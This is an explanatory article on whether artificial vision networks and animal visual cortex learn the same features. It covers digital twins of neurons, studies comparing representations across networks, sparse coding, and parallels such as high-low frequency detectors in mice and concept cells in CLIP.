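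Olah's objection therefore still applies to any single picture, which may contain details the neuron doesn't detect. But the objection is now a much weaker reason to distrust twins altogether.

### Edits in the twin and edits in the animal

In all of these experiments, the only thing researchers changed for the animal was the image on the screen. They silenced filters, traced contributions and tried millions of photographs in the twin, so the finding that one fourth-layer filter is essential for detecting small dots is about the model.

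The mechanism found in the compact models may not carry over to the monkey, whose circuit could produce the same responses in a different way. The risk is greater than with the rebuilt curve circuit, because Cowley and colleagues have no weights from the monkey to compare with their model's. The compact models also pass signals in one direction only, while V4 receives feedback from later areas. If feedback helps suppress responses to large dots, a one-way model could still predict those responses well, but it would have to produce the suppression without feedback.

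The twin does help researchers design a much better experiment. If the dot mechanism is right, silencing the cells that respond to long edges should make a dot-selective neuron respond more to large dots, with less effect on its response to small ones. Without the model, a researcher who silenced cells in V1 or V2 would hardly know which neuron to watch or which picture to show. Matthew Smith, one of the paper's senior researchers, similarly described the compact models to Carnegie Mellon University as a source of intuition and of hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

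### Activity and wiring from the same mouse

Researchers could use anatomy to test part of the prediction, without silencing any cells, if they knew both what each cell responds to and which cells it connects to. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, collected both kinds of data from about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Researchers first recorded roughly 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then mapped the connections in the same tissue, which contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses.

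A foundation model published in the same year links the two. Such a model is a large network that learns from broad data and that researchers then adapt to particular cases, here individual mice. Serre and Pavlick report that this model predicts the responses of new animals and responses to new kinds of stimuli. What the model has learned about a neuron's responses also contains information about the neuron's type, the shape of its branches and its connections.

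Ding and colleagues used the MICrONS data and the foundation model to compare connected neurons. Neurons receiving a connection tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that sent them input, as Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme would suggest. But this is a statistical tendency across many pairs of cells, and it does not show how any one neuron computes its response.

The mouse died before anyone had its wiring diagram, so researchers can't show its neurons a new picture or silence one of them. They can test new stimuli only on the digital twin. An inception loop normally ends with a check in the animal, which is impossible for these neurons, so researchers can only check the same method in other mice.

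Like other connectomes, the diagram doesn't directly record the strength of each connection, although the size of a synapse gives a clue. It also doesn't show how quickly one cell's effect on another fades, or how chemicals released elsewhere in the brain alter that effect. Many of the fibres come from outside the cubic millimetre, so their sources are missing. The units inside the foundation model do not correspond to cells in the diagram. Serre and Pavlick judge that the model's partial agreement with the anatomy does not reveal how the circuits compute.

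### Networks with a fly's wiring

In the fruit fly, researchers can use the wiring diagram as the network's architecture. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's motion pathways. They trained it to detect motion in videos, and through this training it learned the properties that the wiring diagram doesn't supply, such as the strength of individual synapses. The training used no recordings of neurons, yet the responses of many units agreed with physiologists' measurements of the corresponding cells.

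The fly network combines the approach of Yamins and colleagues with real anatomy. Each of its units stands for an identified cell, unlike the hidden units in a mouse or monkey twin, so silencing a unit gives a prediction about that cell. The wiring alone doesn't determine the connection strengths, however. Training can produce different sets of strengths that detect motion about equally well, and only measurements in flies can distinguish between them.

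Cowley had earlier gone further by training a network on the effects of silencing neurons. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) used courtship data from male flies in which researchers had silenced one type of visual neuron at a time. Whenever the network trained on the behavior of flies with a given cell type silenced, the researchers switched off the unit assigned to that type. The units therefore had to account for the behavior of these flies as well as that of intact flies.

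The method depends on genetic tools that can target the same type of cell in different flies. These tools act on the whole cell type, so the match is coarser than one between a single unit and a single neuron. Researchers have no comparable way to pick out the cells that send input to one dot-selective neuron in a macaque's V4.

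## Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

When a layer of a network predicts activity in V4, neuroscientists would like to say that the demands of vision shaped both. If so, a second network trained on the same photographs from different random initial weights should learn much the same features. If it learns quite different ones, the first network's match with V4 may be due more to chance in training than to a general law of vision.

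Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and called this universality. They were deliberately speculating, with Theodor Schwann's example in mind. Biologists still accept two of the three claims he made about cells in 1839, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

### Same features, same circuits, same geometry

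Two networks share a feature if both detect the same thing, such as curves at a particular angle. They share a circuit if they also build the detector the same way, from the same lines at the same positions. They share a geometry if they treat the same pairs of images as similar, whatever their units detect. *Zoom In* covers features and circuits, but most later studies compare geometry, because researchers can do that without working out what any unit responds to.

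Two networks can represent images with the same geometry, meaning the same distances between images, even if their individual units detect different features, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose network A has one unit for furriness, $f$, and one for roundness, $r$, while network B's two units output $(f+r)/\sqrt2$ and $(r-f)/\sqrt2$. B's outputs are a rotated copy of A's, so any two images are exactly as far apart in B as in A, but each of B's units responds to both furriness and roundness. Multiplying the output of A's furriness unit by ten would change the geometry, though the units would still detect the same features.

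In 2020, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and several other designs, some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal". They also warned that two units can respond to the same photographs without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would both respond to photographs of dogs. A proper test would be to carefully identify several features in many networks, then check whether the same weights connect them in each.

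Researchers have since made more progress on features than on circuits. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues described "Rosetta neurons", units that respond to the same patterns in vision networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The evidence on circuits is still mostly single cases, such as the vision transformer that builds a curve detector from line detectors, as InceptionV1 does.

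Olah and colleagues thought their research could continue without universality, but that the kind of work worth doing would change. If universality holds, researchers can compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to every network. If it mostly fails, they will have to pick a few important networks to study and start again whenever engineers replace them.

### Why Gabor filters keep appearing

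Hardly anyone disputes that Gabor-like filters recur in the first layer of networks trained on photographs. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, offered an explanation that doesn't involve recognising anything. Their algorithm describes small patches of natural photographs as sums of elements from a list, and it can adjust the elements. In one version, it minimises

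$$E=\sum_x\Big(I(x)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|$$

where $I(x)$ is the brightness of the patch at pixel $x$, $\phi_i$ is an element and $a_i$ is how much of that element the description uses. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the patch. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients $a_i$, which favours descriptions that use few elements. For each patch, the algorithm finds the cheapest coefficients, and then it changes the elements slightly to lower the cost over many patches. The elements have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise the algorithm could escape the penalty by making them longer and the coefficients smaller.

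A patch of two pixels illustrates this. With $\lambda$ set to 0.1, we can compare two lists of elements that both reconstruct every patch exactly. One list has an element for each pixel, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The other has $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$, which lie along the diagonals on a graph of one pixel's brightness against the other's.

| Patch | Coefficients and cost, single-pixel elements | Coefficients and cost, diagonal elements |
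|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1, cost 0.20 | 1.41 and 0, cost 0.14 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0, cost 0.10 | 0.71 and 0.71, cost 0.14 |

With the diagonal elements, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less when both pixels are bright and to more when only one is. If the algorithm were trained on a mixture of these two patches, the diagonal elements would give a lower average total once more than about 41 per cent of the patches were (1, 1). The best elements therefore depend on the pictures. Photographs are full of edges, and many pixels change together along an edge. An element shaped like a short edge can describe all of those pixels with one coefficient. A very long element would fit few edges, because most edges soon bend or end.

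The form of the penalty matters too. If it were the sum of the squared coefficients, the patch (1, 1) would get the same penalty with either list, since $1^2+1^2=1.41^2$ apart from rounding. Earlier researchers had tried principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which patches vary most and doesn't favor sparse descriptions. In a second paper, Olshausen and Field (1996) point out that this method fails to produce a full set of receptive fields like those of simple cells. The elements their own algorithm learned did resemble those fields, in that each was confined to a small area, had a preferred orientation and responded to detail of a particular size. The algorithm used no labels or animal recordings.

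Olshausen and Field gave a fuller account in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), including codes with more elements than pixels. Wu and colleagues explain that for a patch of 12 by 12 pixels, which has 144 brightness values, algorithms with 144 elements or fewer learn mostly Gabor filters. With more elements, they also learn corners, curves and crosses. The intricate filters that improved Wu and colleagues' predictions of macaque V1 came from this kind of sparse coding, applied to a million patches of natural scenes.

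A network trained to classify photographs learns Gabor filters in its first layer, as do systems with very different objectives. The most likely common cause is the structure of natural images. Because such different systems learn these filters, two networks that share them may still have little in common in later layers.

According to TU Wien's *Do machines see like we do?*, Zahra Babaiee and colleagues there and at MIT found that trained convolutional filters also fall into several simple categories by shape. In some, the central weight dominates. Others are cross-shaped, or have a positive area opposite a negative one. Babaiee notes that physiologists have observed the same patterns in cats and monkeys. But filters with the same shape may not detect the same feature, because filters after the first layer take feature maps as input instead of pixels. A filter with a positive half and a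 negative half detects the edge of a bright area if its input is pixels, but would detect the edge of a furry area if its input were a map of fur.

### The dimensions that networks share

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, compared networks at every depth and on a much larger scale. They used four sets:

| What differs between the networks | Networks | Dimensions compared |
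|---|---|---|
| Random start | 20 ResNet-18s trained on a small version of ImageNet | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 networks trained to classify ImageNet | 149,743 |
| Task | 9 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet pictures | 43,132 |
| Random start, with no training | 20 ResNet-18s | 9,413 |

The tasks in the third row included classifying objects, working out how far a picture had been turned, and solving jigsaw puzzles.

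Chen and Bonner didn't compare units. They broke each layer's activity into principal components, which are separate directions of variation, and asked whether other networks contained each one. For a dimension $d$, they fitted a weighted sum of another network's activity to it, then measured the correlation $r_{d,m}$ between predicted and actual values on images left out of the fit. After repeating this with every other network $m$ in the set, they took the median:

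$$U_d=\operatorname{median}_m\, r_{d,m}$$

A dimension's universality score is near 1 if most of the other networks can reproduce it and near 0 if only its own network has it. Chen and Bonner measured brain similarity the same way, using scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 images, and averaged the results across people. They predicted the network's dimensions from brain activity, which is the reverse of the usual test of neural predictivity. Having a wide variety of features to combine therefore doesn't raise a network's score, although the fit can use about 15,000 locations in each brain.

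Most dimensions scored close to zero on both universality and similarity to the brain, even among networks that differed only in their random initial weights. A small minority were highly universal, and these were also by far the most similar to the brain. Hardly any dimensions were brain-like but found in only a few networks. The pattern held at every depth, in every person and for all three kinds of trained network. In a late layer, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports. Distances between pictures on these dimensions had a correlation of 0.35 with distances based on the meaning of their captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

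Chen and Bonner also reduced each trained network to its ten, or even five, most universal dimensions. The networks' scores for similarity to the brain, measured by representational similarity analysis, hardly fell and on average rose slightly. Two networks could therefore score equally well while differing in nearly everything they had learned outside those dimensions.

Counting idiosyncratic dimensions overstates how much networks disagree. Principal components are ranked by how much of the activity they account for. If ten of a layer's 1,000 components accounted for 90 per cent of its activity, two networks that shared only those ten would differ on 99 per cent of their dimensions but still have most of their activity in common. Chen and Bonner found that the largest components tend to be the most universal, though some of the top ten scored quite low on universality.

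These results also bear on whether convolution causes the similarity among networks, or between networks and brains. Chen and Bonner's 19 architectures included vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let each patch use information from any other, and MLP-Mixers, which combine patches through learned weights. Neither is a convolutional network, so if the shared dimensions came from convolution, neither should have them.

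The untrained networks, which had only the convolutional design, also shared some dimensions, but these were much less brain-like and mostly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark. Convolution alone therefore can't explain the result. However, because the score is a median, a dimension can score near 1 if ten of the 18 other networks predict it well, even if the remaining eight don't, so a high score doesn't prove that every type of architecture has that dimension.

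Another gap is that Chen and Bonner predicted principal components on ordinary photographs, in which a dimension for texture can be mistaken for one for shape, as in Olah and colleagues' example of fur and dogs' bodies. Principal components also aren't necessarily features that a person could name.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a bolder claim about geometry, that as networks improve, they converge on a single statistical model of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real things only from their shadows. In this analogy, the shadows are the photographs and sentences that the networks learn from.

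Their measure uses nearest neighbours. For each image $i$, they list the $k$ other images that network $a$ treats as most similar to it, do the same for network $b$, and count the overlap:

$$s_i=\frac{|N_a(i)\cap N_b(i)|}{k}$$

The score is the average over all the images. Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks were more alike than the weaker ones. Huh and colleagues also compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more closely with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16. With $k=10$, that means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours in a set of 1,024 pairs, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether it is strong.

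They suggest several pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence. Some networks learn by telling things that occur close together from random pairs. The ideal network of this kind represents items $a$ and $b$ so that

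$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+c$$

The left side multiplies the matching numbers in the two representations and adds up the products, and $c$ is a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is $\log 4\approx1.39$. The logarithm is the same whether the events appear as pictures or as sentences, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text end up with the same geometry.

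The proof does not hold if a sentence leaves out something its picture shows, as real captions do. Huh and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a total solar eclipse, which words may never fully convey. They expect this missing information to limit how far vision and language can converge, but say the limit may not matter in practice.

### How the measure changes the answer

Researchers have since challenged both the scores and what they mean. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. When a layer has many units and the test uses few images, even unrelated activity shows some similarity on common measures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. There are 144 pairs to compare between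 two 12-layer networks and 2,304 between two 48-layer networks, so deeper networks are more likely to match well by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the images in one network, so that its response to a cat might line up with the other network's response to a bus. Any similarity that remains must be due to chance. They found the score $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, then rescaled the real score $s$:

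$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.40 with $\tau=0.28$, and a large pair scores 0.50 with $\tau=0.40$. Both corrected scores are 0.17, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language with 204 pairs of networks. After the correction, the correlation between the language models' ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the images, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

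In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that networks agree in detail even about which items are nearest neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a car's ten nearest neighbours may include anything with wheels, because the set contains nothing closer. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, a vision network could find cars in the same pose, while a language model could find captions about the same make of car. The score for a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed level only if $k$, the number of neighbours compared, grew along with the set, so the two models share only broad categories. Recent language models also stopped following the upward trend when the researchers ranked them by reasoning ability.

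The same experiment is more encouraging about whether vision networks agree with one another. In the larger sets, pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data, including two vision networks with different training objectives, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement broke down mainly between networks trained on images and networks trained on text.

Whether separately trained networks converge in overall geometry is still disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting a maximum over layers can remove the trend, so Gröger's result doesn't rule out global convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that nearest-neighbour scores and CKA measure similarity at different scales and also compare different things, so a gap between them doesn't only reflect the difference between local and global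 agreement. Researchers who report that two networks "converge" therefore need to specify the measure, and preferably show the result with several.

A higher score wouldn't show whether networks use the features they share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against mistaking spurious correlations for shared representations, and calls for tests based on tasks. In one such test, model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection, then see whether the hybrid still works. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment that successfully stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on images of places, and found early layers easier to exchange than later ones. Stitching shows that the later layers can use the other network's features, but the trained connection may partly convert them first.

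### Shared designs and shared photographs

Two networks may also be similar because engineers gave them the same design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more alike than trained ones (CKA similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612). An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so a high score by itself is no evidence of a shared model of reality. Chen and Bonner's experiment is stronger on this point because its untrained networks lacked the brain-like dimensions that training produced.

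Networks might also share features because they learned from the same photographs, and this explanation is harder to rule out. All the networks in Chen and Bonner's comparisons of architectures and tasks were trained on ImageNet. As a first check, Chen and Bonner compared four networks of the same design trained on different sets of pictures, which included objects, complex scenes, faces and places. These networks still shared some dimensions, and the shared ones were again the most brain-like. Chen and Bonner call this analysis preliminary. The stitching experiment and the curve detectors in networks trained on places also suggest that shared photographs are not the whole explanation.

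The choice of test images can matter as much as that of training images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the network and the data it receives, so differences between networks can't fully explain why some pairs agree more than others. Koepke's results are an example, since the networks stayed the same and only the set of test images grew.

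Even different collections of photographs have a lot in common, because people usually shoot from eye level, with the camera upright and something interesting near the middle. Training a network on footage from a camera on a mouse's head would be a harder test of whether networks learn the same features, especially if the network also had an unusual design. Chen and Bonner took all 19 of their architectures from one widely used software library, and engineers who design such networks build on one another's work. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are similarly biased, often aiming for human-like systems and favouring designs that run well on existing chips. Olah and colleagues wrote that if studying networks led researchers to predict an unknown feature, and they then found it in biology, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Shared engineering habits and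 similar photographs could not easily explain such a match.

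## Do animal brains contain the features found in networks?

Researchers have reported similarities between network units and neurons for several features. Nobody in Olah's group expected InceptionV1 to have high-low frequency detectors, and neuroscientists only later described similar neurons in mice. But physiologists had found neurons that respond to curves and to particular people years before anyone compared them with units in a network.

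### Fine texture beside coarse

A high-low frequency detector responds when a picture has a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The name refers to spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. It is high in feathers and low in a blurred background. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described fifteen of these units in InceptionV1's module 3a, just before the module with the curve detectors.

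The researchers tested the units much as Olah's group had tested the curve detectors. Feature visualization produced a fine pattern next to a coarse one every time, even with a term that rewarded variety. In photographs, the units responded to a hummingbird's head feathers or a microphone's mesh against a blurred background. They also responded to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, so a change in frequency is enough to activate them even where no object ends. The researchers then made artificial pictures with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and rotated them. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

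The weights show that the network builds all its high-low frequency detectors from the same two groups of units in the previous layer. One group responds to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, more or less regardless of orientation. The detectors differ mainly in how the two groups are arranged in space. If a detector responds to fine patterns on the left and coarse ones on the right, the fine group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the coarse group does the opposite.

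InceptionV1 passes these connections through a narrow layer, which might have made the result look tidier than it is. However, Schubert and colleagues recovered similar pairs of components from networks without one. They found the detectors themselves in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. This is unusually good evidence for universality among networks, because both the feature and its circuit recur.

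The next module in InceptionV1 uses the detectors mostly to find the edges of objects. Eight of the 20 units in that module with the strongest connections from the detectors help to detect boundaries. Many of the later units respond about equally whichever side has the finer detail, which is useful for marking where an object ends.

### Neurons with two-part receptive fields

Schubert and colleagues speculated at the end of their paper that frequency detection might also be common in natural vision, but they named no animal, brain area or test. Researchers found the mouse neurons that seem to fit while studying a different question, how much an image can change before a V1 neuron stops responding to it.

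Ding and colleagues used the inception loop, in which researchers optimize images on a digital twin and then show them to the animal. Their twins modeled 33,714 neurons from 14 mice and predicted a typical neuron's responses with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.71. They tested each of 500 neurons from eight mice with 20 "varied exciting inputs", which are images that differ from one another as much as possible but still excite the neuron strongly.

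The differences among a neuron's 20 images show which changes have little effect on its response. For a simulated simple cell, all 20 were the same striped patch. For a simulated complex cell, the stripes shifted position from image to image. For many of the mouse neurons, one part of the receptive field contained the same pattern in every image, while the other part contained different pieces of a single texture, like patches cut from different places on a roll of patterned cloth.

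To test this description, the researchers built new images that combined the fixed part of a neuron's best image with random pieces of its texture. In the mice, these images produced 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images. Images with texture across the whole receptive field produced only 31 per cent, so the neurons treated the two parts differently.

They also altered one part of the images at a time. Blanking out the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74 per cent, and blanking out the variable part reduced it to 33 per cent. In the images built from texture, replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55 per cent, and using another neuron's texture reduced it to 74 per cent. The wrong pattern in the fixed part seems to reduce the response more than a blank does, though the two tests started from different images.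 This would make sense if some patterns there inhibit the neuron.

The resemblance to InceptionV1 is based on which frequencies the neurons prefer. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, 76.5 per cent preferred a higher frequency in the variable part than in the fixed part, and only about 5 per cent showed the reverse. Simulated simple and complex cells put through the same procedure had no such bias.

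Ding and colleagues then took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and its background with stripes of various widths and angles. The twins predicted that 99.1 per cent of the neurons would respond best to a piece of picture containing a boundary. For 39.2 per cent of neurons, the stripes on either side of that boundary differed only in width, for 21.6 per cent only in angle, and for 38.3 per cent in both. Most simulated simple cells responded best to stripes without a boundary.

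Alexander Ecker says in *How mice see* (2026), a University of Göttingen press release about the study, that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The animals' responses to those images support him. But the frequency preference has less direct support than the two-part structure, because the experiments with striped birds and the measurements of frequency tuning were done on the twins. Even in the twins, frequency in natural images had a small effect. It typically had a correlation with the predicted response of 0.09 in the variable part and −0.14 in the fixed part.

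### How close the match is

The units and the neurons prefer similar pictures, but they differ in several other ways, and some comparisons are not yet possible.

| Property | InceptionV1's detectors | Mouse V1 neurons | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred picture | Fine pattern beside a coarse one | Usually the same | Yes |
| Role in finding boundaries | Supply boundary detectors in the next module | Respond to boundaries, but nobody has traced where the signal goes | Partly |
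| Content of each side | Fine or coarse patterns in general | A particular texture and a particular pattern | No |
| Tolerance of shifts | Not compared between the two sides | Mainly in the part with the texture | Unknown |
| How common | 15 of the 256 units in the module | About three-quarters of the sample showed the frequency bias | No |
| Wiring | Known from the weights | Mostly unknown | Unknown |

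The detectors' reported share differs between the mouse brain and InceptionV1 partly because the two studies defined them differently. The mouse study counted every neuron with a reliable frequency difference in the right direction, however small, while Schubert and colleagues counted only units that looked like dedicated detectors. Applying the mouse study's rule to InceptionV1 might give a much higher count.

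Ding's group became more cautious about the comparison. In April 2025, Ding, Tran and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, that the likeness suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The abstract of the published version, which appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026, doesn't mention artificial units. In the discussion, Ding and colleagues still write that the property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be a common feature of both kinds of system. The milder claim fits the evidence better, because the comparison relies on Schubert's description of the units rather than a test of mice and networks with the same pictures.

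The likeness is also stronger evidence if researchers chose the feature beforehand than if they found it by searching through many. Suppose that each of 100 network features independently has a 3 per cent chance of resembling some kind of neuron by coincidence. Someone who searches through all 100 then has a $1-0.97^{100}$, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one coincidental match. A researcher who names one feature beforehand and looks only for that has a 3 per cent chance.

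The mouse result falls somewhere between these cases. Schubert and colleagues published their description and their guess about natural vision years before the mouse paper, so they can't have shaped the description to fit the neurons. But their guess was too vague to be proved wrong. Ding and colleagues started from the neurons and had many published network features to compare them with. The idea that frequency marks boundaries wasn't new either. Ding's paper cites a 1986 experiment by Klymenko and Weisstein on how differences in spatial frequency affect which part of a picture people see as the object, which is often the part with the higher frequency.

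The mice did not learn to see from photographs, which favours a real connection. A network trained on ImageNet could learn these detectors because cameras blur backgrounds, but that can't be why mice have the neurons. Fur, leaves and bare ground also differ in texture, so both the network and the mice might be using those differences.

### Curved outlines in V4

Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor reported around 2000 that many neurons in macaque V4 respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point on the left. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for the same property in AlexNet. They coined "artiphysiology" to mean studying a network's units as a physiologist studies neurons. They showed AlexNet the 362 pictures from the monkey experiment, made by rotating 51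 simple shapes, and examined 22,096 units.

The standard description of these V4 neurons scores each piece of an outline by

$$g(c,a)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is the curvature, from −1 for a hollow to 1 for a sharp point, and $a$ is the angle at which the piece lies from the centre of the shape. The neuron's preferences are $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ set how strict they are. One V4 neuron had a preferred curvature of 1 and a preferred angle of 180 degrees (the left side), with $\sigma_c=0.39$ and $\sigma_a=23$ degrees. A sharp point on the left scores 1. Move the point 45 degrees round the shape and it scores 0.15. A straight edge on the left scores 0.04.

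Many of AlexNet's units fitted this formula about as well as V4 neurons did. But neurons are noisy, and after a correction for noise, the typical V4 neuron fitted better than the typical unit in any layer. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14 per cent of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the formula, and none came near the best trained units or the best neurons.

V4 neurons keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field, so Pospisil and colleagues tested whether the network's units did too, as well as how closely they fitted the formula. On fit to the centred shapes alone, they would have counted unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer as a good match. Its responses had a correlation of 0.78 with the formula, and it seemed to prefer a sharp point at the upper left. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, it still responded at 87 per cent of its maximum,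 but its preferences among them had almost no relation to the earlier ones. In photographs, it responded to lines and textures at a certain angle, whether or not they belonged to an object's outline.

Only the last four layers typically tolerated shifts as well as V4 neurons. Units in the same layers of the untrained network rarely did, even though its convolution and pooling were identical. So the network had to learn this tolerance, unlike the tolerance of very small shifts, which pooling provides. The best unit overall, in the seventh layer, scored 0.77 for its fit to the formula and 0.91 for tolerance of shifts. The highest corresponding scores among V4 neurons were 0.80 and 0.97, from two separate sets of recordings.

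Pospisil and colleagues consider units in the middle layers the most useful models of V4. One such unit responded to the rounded lower edges of pale objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. Units in the last layers needed more than an outline to respond strongly. Among the final-layer units that most resembled V4 neurons, the best photograph produced over eight times the response that the best simple shape did.

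A monkey V4 neuron that seems to respond to a point might therefore really respond to a point with a certain texture or colour, as found on objects that matter to the monkey. Tests with plain white shapes can't reveal this, so Pospisil and colleagues suggest longer recordings with richer pictures.

They also tried to match individual V4 neurons to units in AlexNet. For each of 109 neurons, they compared how well the curvature formula and the best single unit predicted responses left out of the fit. The formula did better for 56 neurons and the unit for 53, but most of the differences were not significant. A network trained to label photographs therefore contains units that do about as well as a formula designed for V4. For most neurons, though, the units and the formula explained much the same part of the response, so the network mainly reproduced what physiologists already knew.

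Researchers looked for this similarity deliberately, using stimuli chosen because they work in V4. The comparison with an untrained network and the test with shifted shapes make it much more convincing than two pictures that look alike. However, it doesn't directly concern the curve detectors that Olah's group analysed. Those are in InceptionV1 and respond to a curved line or boundary of roughly the right size and angle, while the V4 formula depends on where the curve lies relative to the centre of an object. The best-understood curve circuit and the best-measured similarity to V4 therefore involve different units in different networks. Running the 362 shapes through InceptionV1 would be an easy way to start connecting them.

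### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described human neurons that respond to particular people, such as the actresses Halle Berry and Jennifer Aniston. They recorded the neurons through electrodes that doctors had implanted in patients with epilepsy. The neurons responded to photographs and drawings of the person, and even to the person's written name. Neuroscientists now often call such neurons concept cells.

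*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units like this in CLIP. One responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the word "spider" in a picture. No one has reported a unit this abstract in InceptionV1. Its unit for human faces responds to photographs but hardly to drawings or text.

The brain cells were discovered before the similar units in CLIP. According to the article's credits, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man unit while looking at the pictures that most activated CLIP's units. Nick Cammarata then noticed the parallel with the brain, which became the article's theme.

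CLIP's training also makes the likeness less surprising. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, which often name the person shown, so a unit that responds to both a face and the matching name is useful. Engineers didn't design such units, but they chose a task that rewards linking pictures with words.

Units that respond to particular image content can also appear without training on pictures and captions together. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports such units in language models that had learned only from text, after researchers connected the models to a vision network. Changing those units could remove a concept from the caption that the model wrote, which is evidence that the model used them.

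CLIP represents most people by combinations of units rather than by a unit of their own. Even the units for one person respond to others. Goh and colleagues categorised about 650 pictures that activated a Donald Trump unit to different degrees. Over 90 per cent of the pictures that drove the unit more than 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump, but it also responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. A unit for Barack Obama also responded to Michelle Obama.

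A concept cell may look more specific than a CLIP unit because researchers have tested it less thoroughly. This is hard to check, since physiologists can show each patient only so many pictures. CLIP has no unit just for Jennifer Aniston, but its unit for the television series *Friends* responds to her. If researchers could show CLIP only a small set of pictures, with Aniston as the only member of the cast, they might call it the Jennifer Aniston unit.

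Goh and colleagues compare the units to topics, groups of things that tend to come up together. They avoid the name "concept neurons" because it might lead people to read too much into the units. The Decoder, a news site about AI, notes that the meaning of the 2005 findings is still disputed. Some researchers took the findings as evidence for a "grandmother neuron", a single cell that recognises one person, but that idea is now out of favour.

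Concept cells can also respond to sound, which the CLIP units can't. In later work, Quian Quiroga found cells that respond to a name whether it is spoken or written. The part of CLIP that Goh and colleagues studied takes only pictures, so its units can respond to a name only if it is visible. CLIP has a separate part for text, and training matches the outputs of the two parts, but that is different from having one cell that responds to both sight and sound.

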